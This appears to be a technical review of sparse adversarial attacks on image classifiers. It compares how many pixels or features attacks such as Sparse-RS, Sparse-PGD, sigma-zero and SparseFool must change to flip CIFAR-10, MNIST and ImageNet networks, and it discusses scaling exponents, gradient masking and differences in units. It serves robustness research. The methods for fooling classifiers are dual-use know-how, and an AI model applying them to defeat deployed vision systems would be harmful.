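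Sparse-RS probably falls behind Sparse-PGD at large budgets because its random search runs out of trials. An image may need dozens of helpful changes to flip, and random guesses find helpful pixels slowly among 50,176 positions. The effect is greatest on XCiT, where doubling the budget from 50 to 100 pixels lowers robust accuracy by six points for Sparse-RS and nearly fifteen for Sparse-PGD.

XCiT's gradient is also unusually useful for choosing swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares how often gradient-guided and random swaps lower the margin. Just before step 100 of a search, gradient-guided swaps work 4.3 times as often as random ones on XCiT, but only 1.2 to 2.2 times as often on the ResNets. By step 1,000, the ratio has dropped to 1.6 on XCiT and below 1 on the three ℓ∞-trained ResNets, where random swaps then work better.

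A smaller query budget costs the attacker a good deal. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries and a budget of 100 features. These are the shares of images it left misclassified, including the original mistakes, alongside σ-zero's results with 1,000 gradient steps:

| Network | Sparse-RS, 100 features | Sparse-RS, 150 features | σ-zero, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
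| Engstrom ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' network | 69.1% | 72.2% | 97.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | 45.9% | 47.4% | 78.8% |

On XCiT, more than half of the 45.9% are images that the network got wrong without any attack. Sparse-RS flipped about 25% of the correctly classified images, while σ-zero flipped about 71%. Allowing 150 features instead of 100 raises any Sparse-RS result by at most about three percentage points, so the 2,000-query limit matters more than the feature limit.

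*Pixle* (2022) describes another gradient-free attack, which rearranges a picture's pixels instead of giving them extreme colours. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 it succeeded 94.5% of the time, changing 28.9 pixels on average in about 1,400 iterations. The spread (27.3) is almost as large as the average, which suggests a long tail and a lower median. For comparison, *Pixle* includes a five-pixel version of Su and colleagues' evolutionary search, which succeeded on 47.7% of the images with about 5,100 iterations.

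## Does the required fraction shrink as images get larger?

The fraction of pixels that must change shrinks as images get larger, although the number probably grows. On ordinary networks, the sAA attack leaves 20.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified when it may change 3 pixels, and 17.6% of ImageNet images when it may change 20, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, but the attack needs only about seven times as many changes for a similar effect, so the fraction falls from 0.29% to 0.04%.

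These budgets flip about the same share of the images that each network classifies correctly (an estimated 78% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet), so the difference in accuracy between the two networks doesn't explain the result.

### The scaling exponent

A power law puts such comparisons on one scale:

count = C · dᵃ

Here d is the number of pixels in the image, C is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. If a = 1, the attack always needs the same fraction of the image. If a = 0, it always needs the same number of pixels. In between, the count rises with image size while the fraction falls. Two image sizes are enough to compute a:

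a = ln(count₂ / count₁) / ln(d₂ / d₁) = ln(20 / 3) / ln(49) = 1.90 / 3.89 = 0.49

Other pairs of published counts give other exponents:

| Attack and networks | What the counts have in common | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAA, standard ResNets | about 20% of images still correct | 3 pixels | 20 pixels | 0.49 |
| sAA, standard ResNets | under 1% still correct | 8 pixels | 100 pixels | 0.65 |
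| SparseFool, VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 | median | 11 pixels | 145 pixels | 0.66 |
| SparseFool, VGG-19 and VGG-16 | median | 11 pixels | 90 pixels | 0.54 |
| SparseFool, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | median | 13 pixels | 115 pixels | 0.56 |
| sAA, ℓ∞-trained 18-layer ResNets | about 11% still correct | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 0.07 |
| sAA, ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S12 | about 9% still correct | 20 pixels | more than 100 pixels | above 0.41 |
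| σ-zero, ℓ∞-trained on CIFAR-10, standard on ImageNet | median | 11 features | 5 features | −0.20 |

A power law has two free constants, so it can fit any two points, and none of these pairs shows that the relation is a power law. The exponents are also less precise than two decimals suggest. The first would be 0.59 if the CIFAR-10 network needed 2 pixels instead of 3, and 0.41 if it needed 4. The 0.65 in the second row comes from six surviving images on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

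The required fraction is certain to be smaller for the ImageNet network than for the CIFAR-10 network, however good the attacks are. If the fraction were constant, 20 pixels on ImageNet would correspond to 0.4 of a pixel on CIFAR-10, but an attack must change at least one. Since 20 is an upper bound for the ImageNet network and 1 is a lower bound for the CIFAR-10 network, the true exponent for this pair is at most ln(20)/ln(49), or 0.77. The rise in the pixel count is less certain because it depends on the attacks being reasonably good. A better attack might bring the ImageNet network's accuracy down to a fifth with far fewer than 20 pixels, which would lower the exponent.

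SparseFool gives similar exponents even though its counts are much too high. Modas and colleagues tested it on two standard networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The eight possible pairs give exponents from 0.43 to 0.66, assuming all the ImageNet images are 224×224. The highest comes from pairing VGG-19 with the ImageNet network that needed the most pixels. An attack that overcounts by the same factor at both sizes still gives the right exponent, because the factor cancels. SparseFool's factor seems to be similar at both sizes. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its median of 13 pixels is 6.5 times the median of 2 from the extended one-pixel attack. On ImageNet, its median of 115 for ResNet-101 is about six times the 20 pixels that flip most images on ResNet-50.

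MNIST is not a useful third data point because its images are too close in size to CIFAR-10's, at 784 pixels against 1,024. SparseFool's median falls from 13 pixels on MNIST to 11 on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, which gives an exponent of about −0.6, but the difference between handwritten digits and colour photographs outweighs any effect of the number of pixels.

### Adversarially trained networks

The ℓ∞-trained ResNets have a much lower exponent because the pixel count hardly rises from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Changing 15 pixels leaves Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correct on 10.8% of images, and changing 20 leaves Salman and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-18 correct on 11.4%.

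Part of this comes from mistakes on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies only 55.62% of unaltered images correctly, and changing 20 pixels flips about 70% of those. If Gowal and colleagues' network is between 80% and 90% accurate, changing 9 or 10 pixels flips the same share of the images it classifies correctly, which puts the exponent at about 0.2.

XCiT-S12, an architecture that Debenedetti and colleagues trained on both datasets, behaves more like the standard networks. It still classifies 8.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after 20 pixels are changed, and 14.7% of ImageNet images after 100. If ImageNet accuracy keeps falling at the rate it does between 50 and 100 pixels, it will reach 8.9% at around 140 pixels, which gives an exponent of 0.50. The choice of network can therefore change the exponent by several tenths.

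Cinà and colleagues report σ-zero medians of 11 features on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, but only the CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. In the sAA results, ℓ∞ training multiplies the CIFAR-10 count by three to five. Dividing 11 by that factor gives 2 to 4 features for a standard CIFAR-10 network, which is below the ImageNet median, so the reported medians don't show that larger images need fewer changes.

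The medians also fall at different points among the correctly classified images, because misclassified images count as zeros. If the ImageNet network has about 70% accuracy, as is usual for a ResNet-18, σ-zero reaches the median after flipping the easiest 29% of the images the network classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies at most 13.3% of its images, because that was the total share it got wrong when the BB attack could change up to 24 features, including images it misclassified without an attack. Its median therefore lies at least 42% of the way through its correctly classified images, ordered from easiest to hardest to flip.

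A fairer comparison with σ-zero uses adversarially trained networks for both datasets and counts only the images they classify correctly. With 24 features, σ-zero flips between 73% and 77% of these images on the CIFAR-10 network. On Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, it flips 63% with 24 features and 80% with 50, so matching the CIFAR-10 result takes roughly 40 features. The exponent is then about 0.13, close to the values for sAA on ℓ∞-trained ResNets.

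### What a linear model predicts

A simple model shows where an exponent near one half could come from. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the pixel values. Each pixel then has a fixed gain, the largest fall in the margin that changing it can cause, and the gains of different pixels add up. Write g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ g₃ and so on for the gains in descending order, and m for the margin of the original image. Changing k pixels can lower the margin by at most g₁ + … + gₖ, and an attacker who picks the top k pixels achieves exactly that. So:

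minimal count = the smallest k for which g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ > m

With a margin of 2.1 and gains of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the running sums are 0.9, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.7. The third sum is the first to exceed the margin, so the minimal count is 3. If there are several wrong classes, each has its own margin and gains, and the minimal count is the smallest count for any of them. Picking the best pixels one at a time is optimal here, unlike in the earlier example with pixels A, B and C, because no pixel's gain depends on which others have changed.

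Real networks are not linear, but adding up the effects of separate pixel changes works well for small adjustments in the middle of a search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the effect of swapping two pixels with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The correlation is between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 networks tested. These effects were measured by actually changing the pixels, and the gradient often predicts their sizes badly.

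If all gains have the same size g, the minimal count is the first whole number above m/g. If the margin stays the same while g shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the count grows in proportion to √d, so a = 0.5. √d is 7 times larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, so 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 would become 21 on ImageNet, compared with the actual figure of 20.

The way engineers set a network's weights before training gives a reason to expect gains of that size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) starts with a single neuron that adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the typical size of the weights stayed fixed, the output would vary more as d grew. To prevent this, the standard method gives each weight a variance of 1/d, and therefore a typical size of 1/√d. Each weight is the derivative of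 the output with respect to its input, so each input's influence shrinks as 1/√d.

If an attacker shifts all d inputs by a small amount ε, each in its most harmful direction, the output moves by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d, so the total influence still grows with d. The team therefore expects networks with larger inputs to be more vulnerable to small shifts of every pixel.

The team proves the same scaling for deep networks with fully connected or convolutional layers whose neurons output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The proof applies only to untrained networks, whose weights are random. It also doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, although the team expects the principle to extend to them. Both standard networks in the sAA comparison have residual connections.

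Random weights vary in size, which lowers the prediction slightly. Suppose the gains are distributed like the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution. The top 3 of 1,024 gains then average 3.3 times the normal distribution's standard deviation, while the top 18 of 50,176 average 3.8 times, because a larger sample contains more extreme values. The number of pixels needed therefore rises from 3 to about 18 instead of 21, which gives an exponent of 0.46.

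Equal gains are the worst case for the attacker. The top k gains always add up to at least k times the average gain, so for a given average, unequal gains either lower the pixel count or leave it unchanged. If the average gain falls as 1/√d and the margin doesn't change, the count can therefore grow no faster than √d as images become very large. Between two particular image sizes, it can grow faster than that if the gains are very unequal on the smaller images and more even on the larger ones.

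The close match between 21 and 20 is not strong evidence for this explanation, which assumes that the two trained networks have the same margins and that their gains are still the sizes expected from random weights.

### Enlarging the same pictures

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the scaling still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, so the largest version has 64 times as many pixels but no new information. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters and a very similar structure. They attacked the networks by shifting every feature by up to 0.08% of its range.

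Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes, but the sum of the absolute gradients grew in proportion to √d, as in the calculation for random weights. Networks for larger images were also easier to fool. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth in the gradients and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

The team also did the reverse, using pictures with real detail: they shrank about 80,000 ImageNet images from 256×256. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way. Increasing image size alone can therefore make a network more vulnerable to small shifts of every pixel.

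Whether the number of pixels that must change follows the same rule depends on how the network uses the extra pixels. For example, a CIFAR-10 image that 3 pixels can flip could be enlarged 7-fold per side to 224×224, the usual ImageNet size. The original network could then classify it after an added step that shrinks it back to 32×32.

If the step averages each 7×7 block, changing one pixel moves the average by only 1/49 of that pixel's change, so the attacker has to change all 49 pixels to turn a block fully white or black. The 3 pixels become 147, which is still 0.29% of the image, and a = 1. Slightly fewer may be enough, because the attacker may not need to change the last block completely.

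If the step instead keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the other 48, the attacker needs to change only 3 pixels. The fraction falls to 0.006%, and a = 0.

A step that keeps the brightest value in each block falls between the two. One white pixel turns a block white, but all 49 pixels must be black to turn it black. Convolutional networks often use such a step, called max pooling, though usually after at least one layer of filters.

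The measured count of 20 lies between 3 and 147, close to what random weights would give. With random weights, each pixel in the larger image would have a seventh of the influence of a pixel in the smaller image, so it would take about seven of them to have the same effect as one pixel in the smaller image.

An attacker who shifts every pixel slightly does equally well whether the network averages each block or keeps one pixel from it. If all 49 pixels in a block move by ε, their average moves by ε, and so does each pixel. The sum of the absolute gradients is also the same, because averaging splits a block's influence into 49 equal parts, while sampling gives it all to one pixel. Two networks can therefore be equally vulnerable to small shifts even though flipping one requires changing 49 times as many pixels as flipping the other. For this reason, the resizing experiment by Simon-Gabriel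 and colleagues can't determine the exponent for pixel counts.

The team concludes that adversarial training on the enlarged images acts as if the network first reduced them to their original size. If it did so by averaging, the pixel exponent would be 1. The ℓ∞-trained ResNets have exponents of 0.1 or 0.2, which is closer to the case where the network relies on a few pixels per block. In the 2026 preprint, the gradient's predicted gains are concentrated in far fewer pixels on the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNets than on the CIFAR-10 networks. But those networks differ in much more than image size, so this is only one possible explanation of the low exponents.

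No one seems to have published pixel counts for the same images at several resolutions. They would be simple to measure by training a new network at each size on the same enlarged CIFAR-10 images and running sAA instead of the attack on all pixels.

### What else differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Without such an experiment, the exponents mix the effect of image size with every other difference between the two datasets. Because the ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, any other difference that doubles or halves the ImageNet count raises or lowers the exponent by ln(2)/ln(49), or about 0.18.

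Having more classes probably lowers the required fraction. A CIFAR-10 image has 9 wrong labels and an ImageNet image has 999, many of them similar to the right one. In one example from Modas and colleagues, a Chihuahua becomes a French bulldog. The minimal count is the fewest pixel changes needed to reach any wrong class, so more classes give the attacker more chances of finding one nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 for their shrinking experiment. Measuring pixel counts on such a network would show how much of the difference comes from the labels, because changing one breed of dog into another would no longer count as a success.

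The networks' accuracy has little effect on the main sAA comparison, as the nearly equal success rates of 78% and 77% show. It can affect SparseFool's medians more, because they include images that the network had already misclassified. The ImageNet networks were wrong on 22% to 28% of unaltered images, compared with about 7% on CIFAR-10. If misclassified images tend to have small margins, they lower the ImageNet medians and make the exponent look lower than it is.

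The choice of architecture can raise or lower the required fraction. SparseFool's ImageNet medians range from 0.14% of the pixels on Inception-v3 to 0.29% on DenseNet-161, about twice as many, though the two networks have almost the same accuracy. Comparing the same family across datasets, VGG with VGG or ResNet with ResNet, removes some of this variation but not all, since the ImageNet versions have a different number of layers and process the image in different steps.

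The number and fraction of pixels also depend on whether the attacker changes the picture before or after it is resized for the network. The ImageNet figures are for attacks on pictures already reduced to 224×224. Suppose the attacker must instead change a 448×448 photograph before software halves its width and height. If the software averages each 2×2 block, an attack that needs 20 pixels at 224×224 may need up to 80, which is the same fraction of the larger picture. If the software keeps one pixel in four, 20 pixels are still enough, and the fraction falls to 0.01%.

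An incomplete search tends to raise the exponent instead. Each attack in the preprint had 10,000 steps at both image sizes, although blind swaps need about 50 times as many steps to find the same number of helpful pixels on ImageNet. A search of equal length is therefore more likely to miss a solution there.

Run time is a practical reason not to increase the number of steps. *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports run times per image for several attacks that may change each feature by at most 8/255 of its range. The attack it introduces takes about 9 times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and three others, including Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, take 32 to 44 times as long.

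There is weak evidence that sAA misses more on the larger images. Counting the images that only GRS flips lowers robust accuracy by 2.6 points at 20 pixels on ImageNet and by 1.5 points at 3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

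## Why do attacks report different counts for the same model?

Two attacks on the same network and the same test images can report medians that differ more than a hundredfold. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero and six other minimum-norm attacks for 1,000 steps each, and let all of them change every colour channel separately. They tried one of the six, BB, with two kinds of starting image. These are the median numbers of features changed, with failed runs counted as infinite:

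| Attack | MNIST, CNN-DDN | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| BB, starting from an image of another class | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| BB, default start | 18 | infinite | not tested |
| FMN | 29 | 26 | 12 |
| VFGA | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| PDPGD | 38 | 63 | not tested |
| EAD | 49 | 90 | 460 |
| SparseFool | 469 | 3,072 | not tested |

An attack can overestimate the true minimal count but never underestimate it, so the lowest median in each column is the most accurate. The highest finite median is 29 times the lowest on MNIST, 279 times on CIFAR-10 and 92 times on ImageNet.

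### Attacks that minimise the total change

SparseFool and EAD (the elastic-net attack) have the highest finite medians. Both are designed to keep the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation small, and a hundred changes of 0.01 have the same ℓ1 norm as one change of 1. On a linear classifier, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm still changes only the few most effective features. But if changing a feature has less effect the further it is changed, the perturbation with the smallest norm changes many features a little.

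EAD eventually made the ImageNet ResNet-18 misclassify every image. But with changes to at most 24 features, the network was wrong on only 35.4% of images, including those it misclassified before the attack, and with at most 50 features, on 36.3%. σ-zero reached 82.6% and 95.9% at the same limits.

SparseFool's results on the adversarially trained MNIST network are even more lopsided. The network misclassified 6.76% of images with at most 50 features changed and 96.98% eventually, so about nine in ten images took more than 50 changes. On LeNet, an ordinary MNIST network, SparseFool's median was 13. The adversarially trained network probably violates SparseFool's assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

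The size of the error also varies among protected networks, so no fixed factor could correct SparseFool's counts. On two ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 networks, SparseFool's medians were 3,072 and 69, while σ-zero's were 32 and 20.

Other norms don't offer an obvious replacement. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 and found the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes at p = 1.3 to 1.5. But they deliberately measured sparsity in a way that neglects tiny changes. One of their measures, the Hoyer measure, is

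(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

for N features, and equals 1 when only one feature changes. Suppose an attack changes one CIFAR-10 feature by 1 and the other 3,071 by 0.001 each. The Hoyer measure is 0.94, close to the maximum, although the attack has changed every feature in the image.

### Failed runs and starting images

BB's median on the CIFAR-10 network is infinite because many of its runs failed. If Cinà and colleagues had recorded each failure as a change to every feature, BB's median would be 3,072, the same as SparseFool's.

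SparseFool's median of 3,072 has a different cause. The attack succeeded on 56.39% of the images, so the median falls among its successes. This means at least 6% of all the test images flipped only after SparseFool had changed all 3,072 features.

Leaving failures out of the median would make an unreliable attack look better. On an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network, BB succeeded on 58.64% of images and had a median of 33 features. It flipped 38.73% of all images within 24 features, about two thirds of its successes, so the median over successes alone would be at most 24.

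BB fails so often because it needs a misclassified image to start from and stops when it can't find one. Starting from a test image of another class solves this problem. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rises from 14.7% to 100% and the median count becomes 16.

The same change can also raise the counts. On CNN-Trades, the other MNIST network in the comparison, BB changed a median of 18 features with its default start and 89 when it started from another class. Both versions succeeded on every image, so the difference comes from where the search ended. Starting from another digit may lead BB to a part of the boundary where it can't restore many more pixels.

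### Limits on queries

An attacker who sees only labels usually needs many queries, but a high pixel count doesn't always mean that the attack ran out of queries. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, report that their label-only method changed 53% of an MNIST image, 66% of a CIFAR-10 image and 71% of an ImageNet image with 4,000 queries. Their formula counts input dimensions, so the percentages for colour images probably refer to features (individual colour-channel values) rather than pixels. They tested 100 images per dataset.

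The method uses three quarters of its queries to run Sign-OPT, an older attack that looks for a change of small Euclidean length and alters the whole image. It then restores random groups of features to their original values, checks whether the label stays wrong, and scores each feature by how unnecessary its change seems. It ends by restoring every feature that scores above a cutoff.

More queries made the result less sparse:

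| Dataset | Queries | Share changed | Median Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 53.1% | 1.41 |
| | 14,000 | 69.7% | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 66.2% | 0.24 |
| | 12,000 | 92.5% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 71.4% | 4.76 |
| | 160,000 | 89.8% | 0.32 |

With more queries, Sign-OPT finds a shorter change that only just crosses the boundary, and restoring part of it then tends to bring back the correct label. The second stage can restore features but can't enlarge the remaining changes to compensate, so the method never tries the few large changes that a sparse attack relies on. Zhou and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted changes that are hard to see as well as sparse.

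Query limits do matter for Sparse-RS. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, the ImageNet XCiT still classified 52.6% of images correctly after Sparse-RS attacked it with 2,000 queries and a budget of 150 features. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it classified 40.3% correctly after an attack with 10,000 queries and a budget of 50 pixels, which also contain 150 features. The two tests used different images, but the 12-point gap is too large to be due to chance. On MNIST, 2,000 queries are plenty because there are only 784 positions to search. CNN-Trades misclassified 98.9% of images after Sparse-RS changed up to 24 features, slightly more than the 98.1% for σ-zero.

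### Misleading gradients

The largest disagreements between current attacks come from networks whose gradients point the wrong way. The clearest case is sAT, the CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and colleagues trained against their own attack, Sparse-PGD. These are the shares of test images it still classifies correctly:

| Pixel budget k | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
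| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Raising the budget from 5 to 30 pixels lowers robust accuracy by 8 points under Sparse-PGD but by more than 53 under Sparse-RS. An experimenter who used only Sparse-PGD would conclude that the median number of pixels needed to flip the network's prediction is above 30. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, shows that the median is at most 15.

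Other gradient attacks fail in the same way. When allowed to change 20 pixels, σ-zero leaves 78.4% of the images correctly classified, PGD₀ 75.7% and GreedyPixel 73.5%. On sTRADES, the related network with a different training objective, these attacks and Sparse-PGD leave between 80.5% and 85.8% correctly classified, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS. Someone who ran only the gradient attacks could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the network is robust.

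*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing each pixel. The test stops a search just before its 1,000th step, on 64 images that have not yet flipped. It then changes each unchanged pixel in turn to the colour indicated by the gradient, and compares the predicted fall in the margin with the actual one. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if the gradient ranked the pixels perfectly and 0 if its ranking were no better than chance.

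On nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the correlation is between 0.11 and 0.28. It is −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES, so on those two models, pixels with high gradient scores tend to be worse than the others. Choosing colours by gradient is also no real improvement on guessing, since it finds the best of the eight corner colours 13% of the time on sAT and 11% on sTRADES, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

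A gradient can mislead even without such training, because changing a pixel completely is a large step. The preprint gives a bound on the error:

|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient at that pixel can change as its colour changes. Let v be the change to the pixel. As the pixel changes, the gradient drifts by at most λ times the distance covered, so the average drift is at most λ‖v‖/2. Multiplying by the length ‖v‖ gives an error of at most λ‖v‖²/2. No channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

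Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a colour pixel will lower the margin by 0.5. If λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin must fall by at least 0.2. If λ is 1, the error can reach 1.5, so the margin might rise by 1. The bound explains how the gradient can fail, but it can't be used to predict where, because neural networks are only piecewise smooth.

The gradient can mispredict how changing a pixel affects the margin. On Wong and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, it predicts that changing each of the top 0.1% of unchanged pixels will lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but the margin rises by 0.053. On Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, changing the top pixels does lower the margin, but by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

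Training against Sparse-PGD reinforces anything in a network that makes the attack fail, whether real robustness or gradient masking, in which the gradient fails to point toward a wrong label. sAT appears to have both. Even under Sparse-RS, it classifies 35.2% of images correctly at 20 pixels, about twice as many as any of the nine RobustBench networks.

A misleading gradient hurts GRS less because GRS accepts only proposals that lower the margin. It leaves 34.8% of images correctly classified on sAT and 58.0% on sTRADES. When it accepts every proposal, the sTRADES figure rises to 87.2%. GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, and this is still unexplained because the gradient has no advantage there in any of the preprint's measurements of single changes.

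Of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks in the preprint, Sparse-RS, the random search attack, is stronger on seven and Sparse-PGD on five. On Sehwag and colleagues' ℓ2-trained network, for example, Sparse-PGD leaves 5.8% of images correctly classified at 20 pixels, while Sparse-RS leaves 10.9%.

The two groups differ in how well the gradient ranks the already changed pixels by their contribution. The rank correlation is at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD does better and at most 0.25 on the other seven. This diagnostic is promising, but 12 networks are too few to establish a rule.

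### Features, pixels and windows

Some disagreements come from the unit in which an attack keeps its changes few. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present ATOS, a gradient attack that can minimise features, pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels. They also ran PGD₀, which limits pixels, and GSA, an older attack that starts with a dense change and gradually makes it sparse, feature by feature. They attacked only correctly classified images and accepted any wrong label. Each entry gives the number of features changed, then the number of pixels:

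| Attack | What it keeps small | CIFAR-10, small CNN | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | ImageNet, ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOS | features | 14 / 10 | 141 / 131 | 371 / 283 |
| ATOS | pixels | 18 / 6 | 256 / 98 | 605 / 211 |
| GSA | features | 21 / 15 | 548 / 503 | 165 / 142 |
| PGD₀ | pixels | 21 / 7 | 1,179 / 393 | 509 / 170 |

Which of two attacks is sparser can depend on whether changes are counted in features or pixels, so a comparison needs to state the unit. On the CIFAR-10 network, GSA and PGD₀ both change 21 features, but GSA spreads them over 15 pixels and PGD₀ over 7. The feature version of ATOS changes 7 fewer features than PGD₀ but 3 more pixels.

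Switching ATOS from minimising features (single colour channels of a pixel) to minimising pixels lowers its pixel count by 40% on CIFAR-10 and by 25% on both ImageNet networks. An attack that minimises features gains nothing by changing a second channel of the same pixel, so it usually changes a different pixel. On ResNet-152, the feature version changes an average of 1.08 features in each pixel it alters, while the pixel version changes 2.6.

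These figures are useful for comparing units, but the counts are high. Heshmati and colleagues don't state whether they are means or medians. On ViT-S/16, a transformer, the pixel version of ATOS changes 211 pixels, while PGD₀ changes 170 with the same 100% success rate and GSA changes 142 with 99.9%. These results contradict the paper's claim that ATOS consistently changes the fewest pixels, with one exception among the harder targeted attacks.

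For grouped changes, the team counted how many 8×8 windows contain at least one changed pixel. A window starts at every possible position, so a single pixel lies in 64 overlapping windows unless it is near the edge. On the CIFAR-10 network, the group version of ATOS changed 15 pixels, more than twice as many as the pixel version, to keep the changes close together. Those 15 pixels touched 146 windows.

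Counting windows instead of pixels can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On ResNet-152, the group attack GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS (558 versus 666) but touched more windows (1,392 versus 998). GSE succeeded on 98.4% of the images and ATOS on all of them.

### Two papers, two verdicts on σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 configurations, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* places it well behind them on CIFAR-10. Each paper introduces the attack that wins its comparison.

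Cinà and colleagues name one exception in their comparison, an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network on which Sparse-PGD did slightly better than σ-zero. Their results contain a second, an MNIST network on which Sparse-RS beat σ-zero by 0.8 points. They may have left this one out because Sparse-RS works without gradients, so they don't regard it as a direct competitor. Margins this small mean little, because the results of Sparse-RS differed by up to 1.6 points between the official version and the one the preprint's team rebuilt in their own code.

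The two papers measured different things. Cinà and colleagues set budgets in features and gave gradient attacks 1,000 steps, while the preprint set budgets in pixels and allowed 10,000 steps. The preprint ran σ-zero with its default settings, which minimise the number of changed features, and then checked whether the result fitted the pixel budget. If σ-zero found one change of 15 features in 5 pixels and another of 12 features in 12 pixels, it would keep the second. With a budget of 10 pixels, the preprint would then record a failure, even though the first change fitted the budget.

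Both papers attacked an XCiT that Debenedetti and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which allows a fairly direct test of the unit. These are the shares of images still correct:

| Attack | 50 features, 1,000 steps | 150 features, 1,000 steps | 50 pixels, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 34.9% | 14.2% | 37.2% |
| Sparse-PGD (better version) | not tested | 24.0% | 30.5% |

A budget of 50 pixels allows changes to 150 features, but σ-zero does about as well with 50 pixels as with 50 features. It evidently changes little more than one channel per pixel, like the feature version of ATOS on ResNet-152. Sparse-PGD changes all three channels and loses much less when the budget is in pixels. This difference in units is enough to explain why σ-zero leads Sparse-PGD by 10 points when the budget is in features and trails it by 7 when the budget is in pixels.

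On CIFAR-10, the main comparisons in the two papers have no network in common, so the effect of the unit has to be estimated. ATOS needed 6 pixels when it minimised pixels and 10 when it minimised features. If that ratio holds elsewhere, an attack that minimises features gets as far with 20 pixels as an equally good pixel attack gets with 12. The robust accuracy under sAA at 60% of the budget then predicts what σ-zero should leave:

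| Network | Pixel budget k | sAA | Predicted for σ-zero from the unit alone | σ-zero, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 5.7% | 20.6% | 26.7% |
| ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | 20 | 6.3% | about 18% | 23.3% |
| ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 4.7% | about 24% | 26.9% |
| sAT | 20 | 35.2% | about 54% | 78.4% |

By this estimate, the unit accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the gap on the first three networks, but less than half on sAT, where misleading gradients probably cause the rest. The estimate is rough because the 60% ratio comes from another attack on one small network, and the predictions at 12 pixels are interpolated between 10 and 15.

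σ-zero searches without a budget, but this probably makes little difference. Cinà and colleagues ran the attack twice on each of four CIFAR-10 networks, once to the end and once stopping at the first success within 24 features. The success rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The number of steps may matter more, since rival attacks can match σ-zero when they run longer. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero "remains competitive" when gradient attacks get 2,500 or 5,000 steps, a weaker claim than they make for 1,000 steps.

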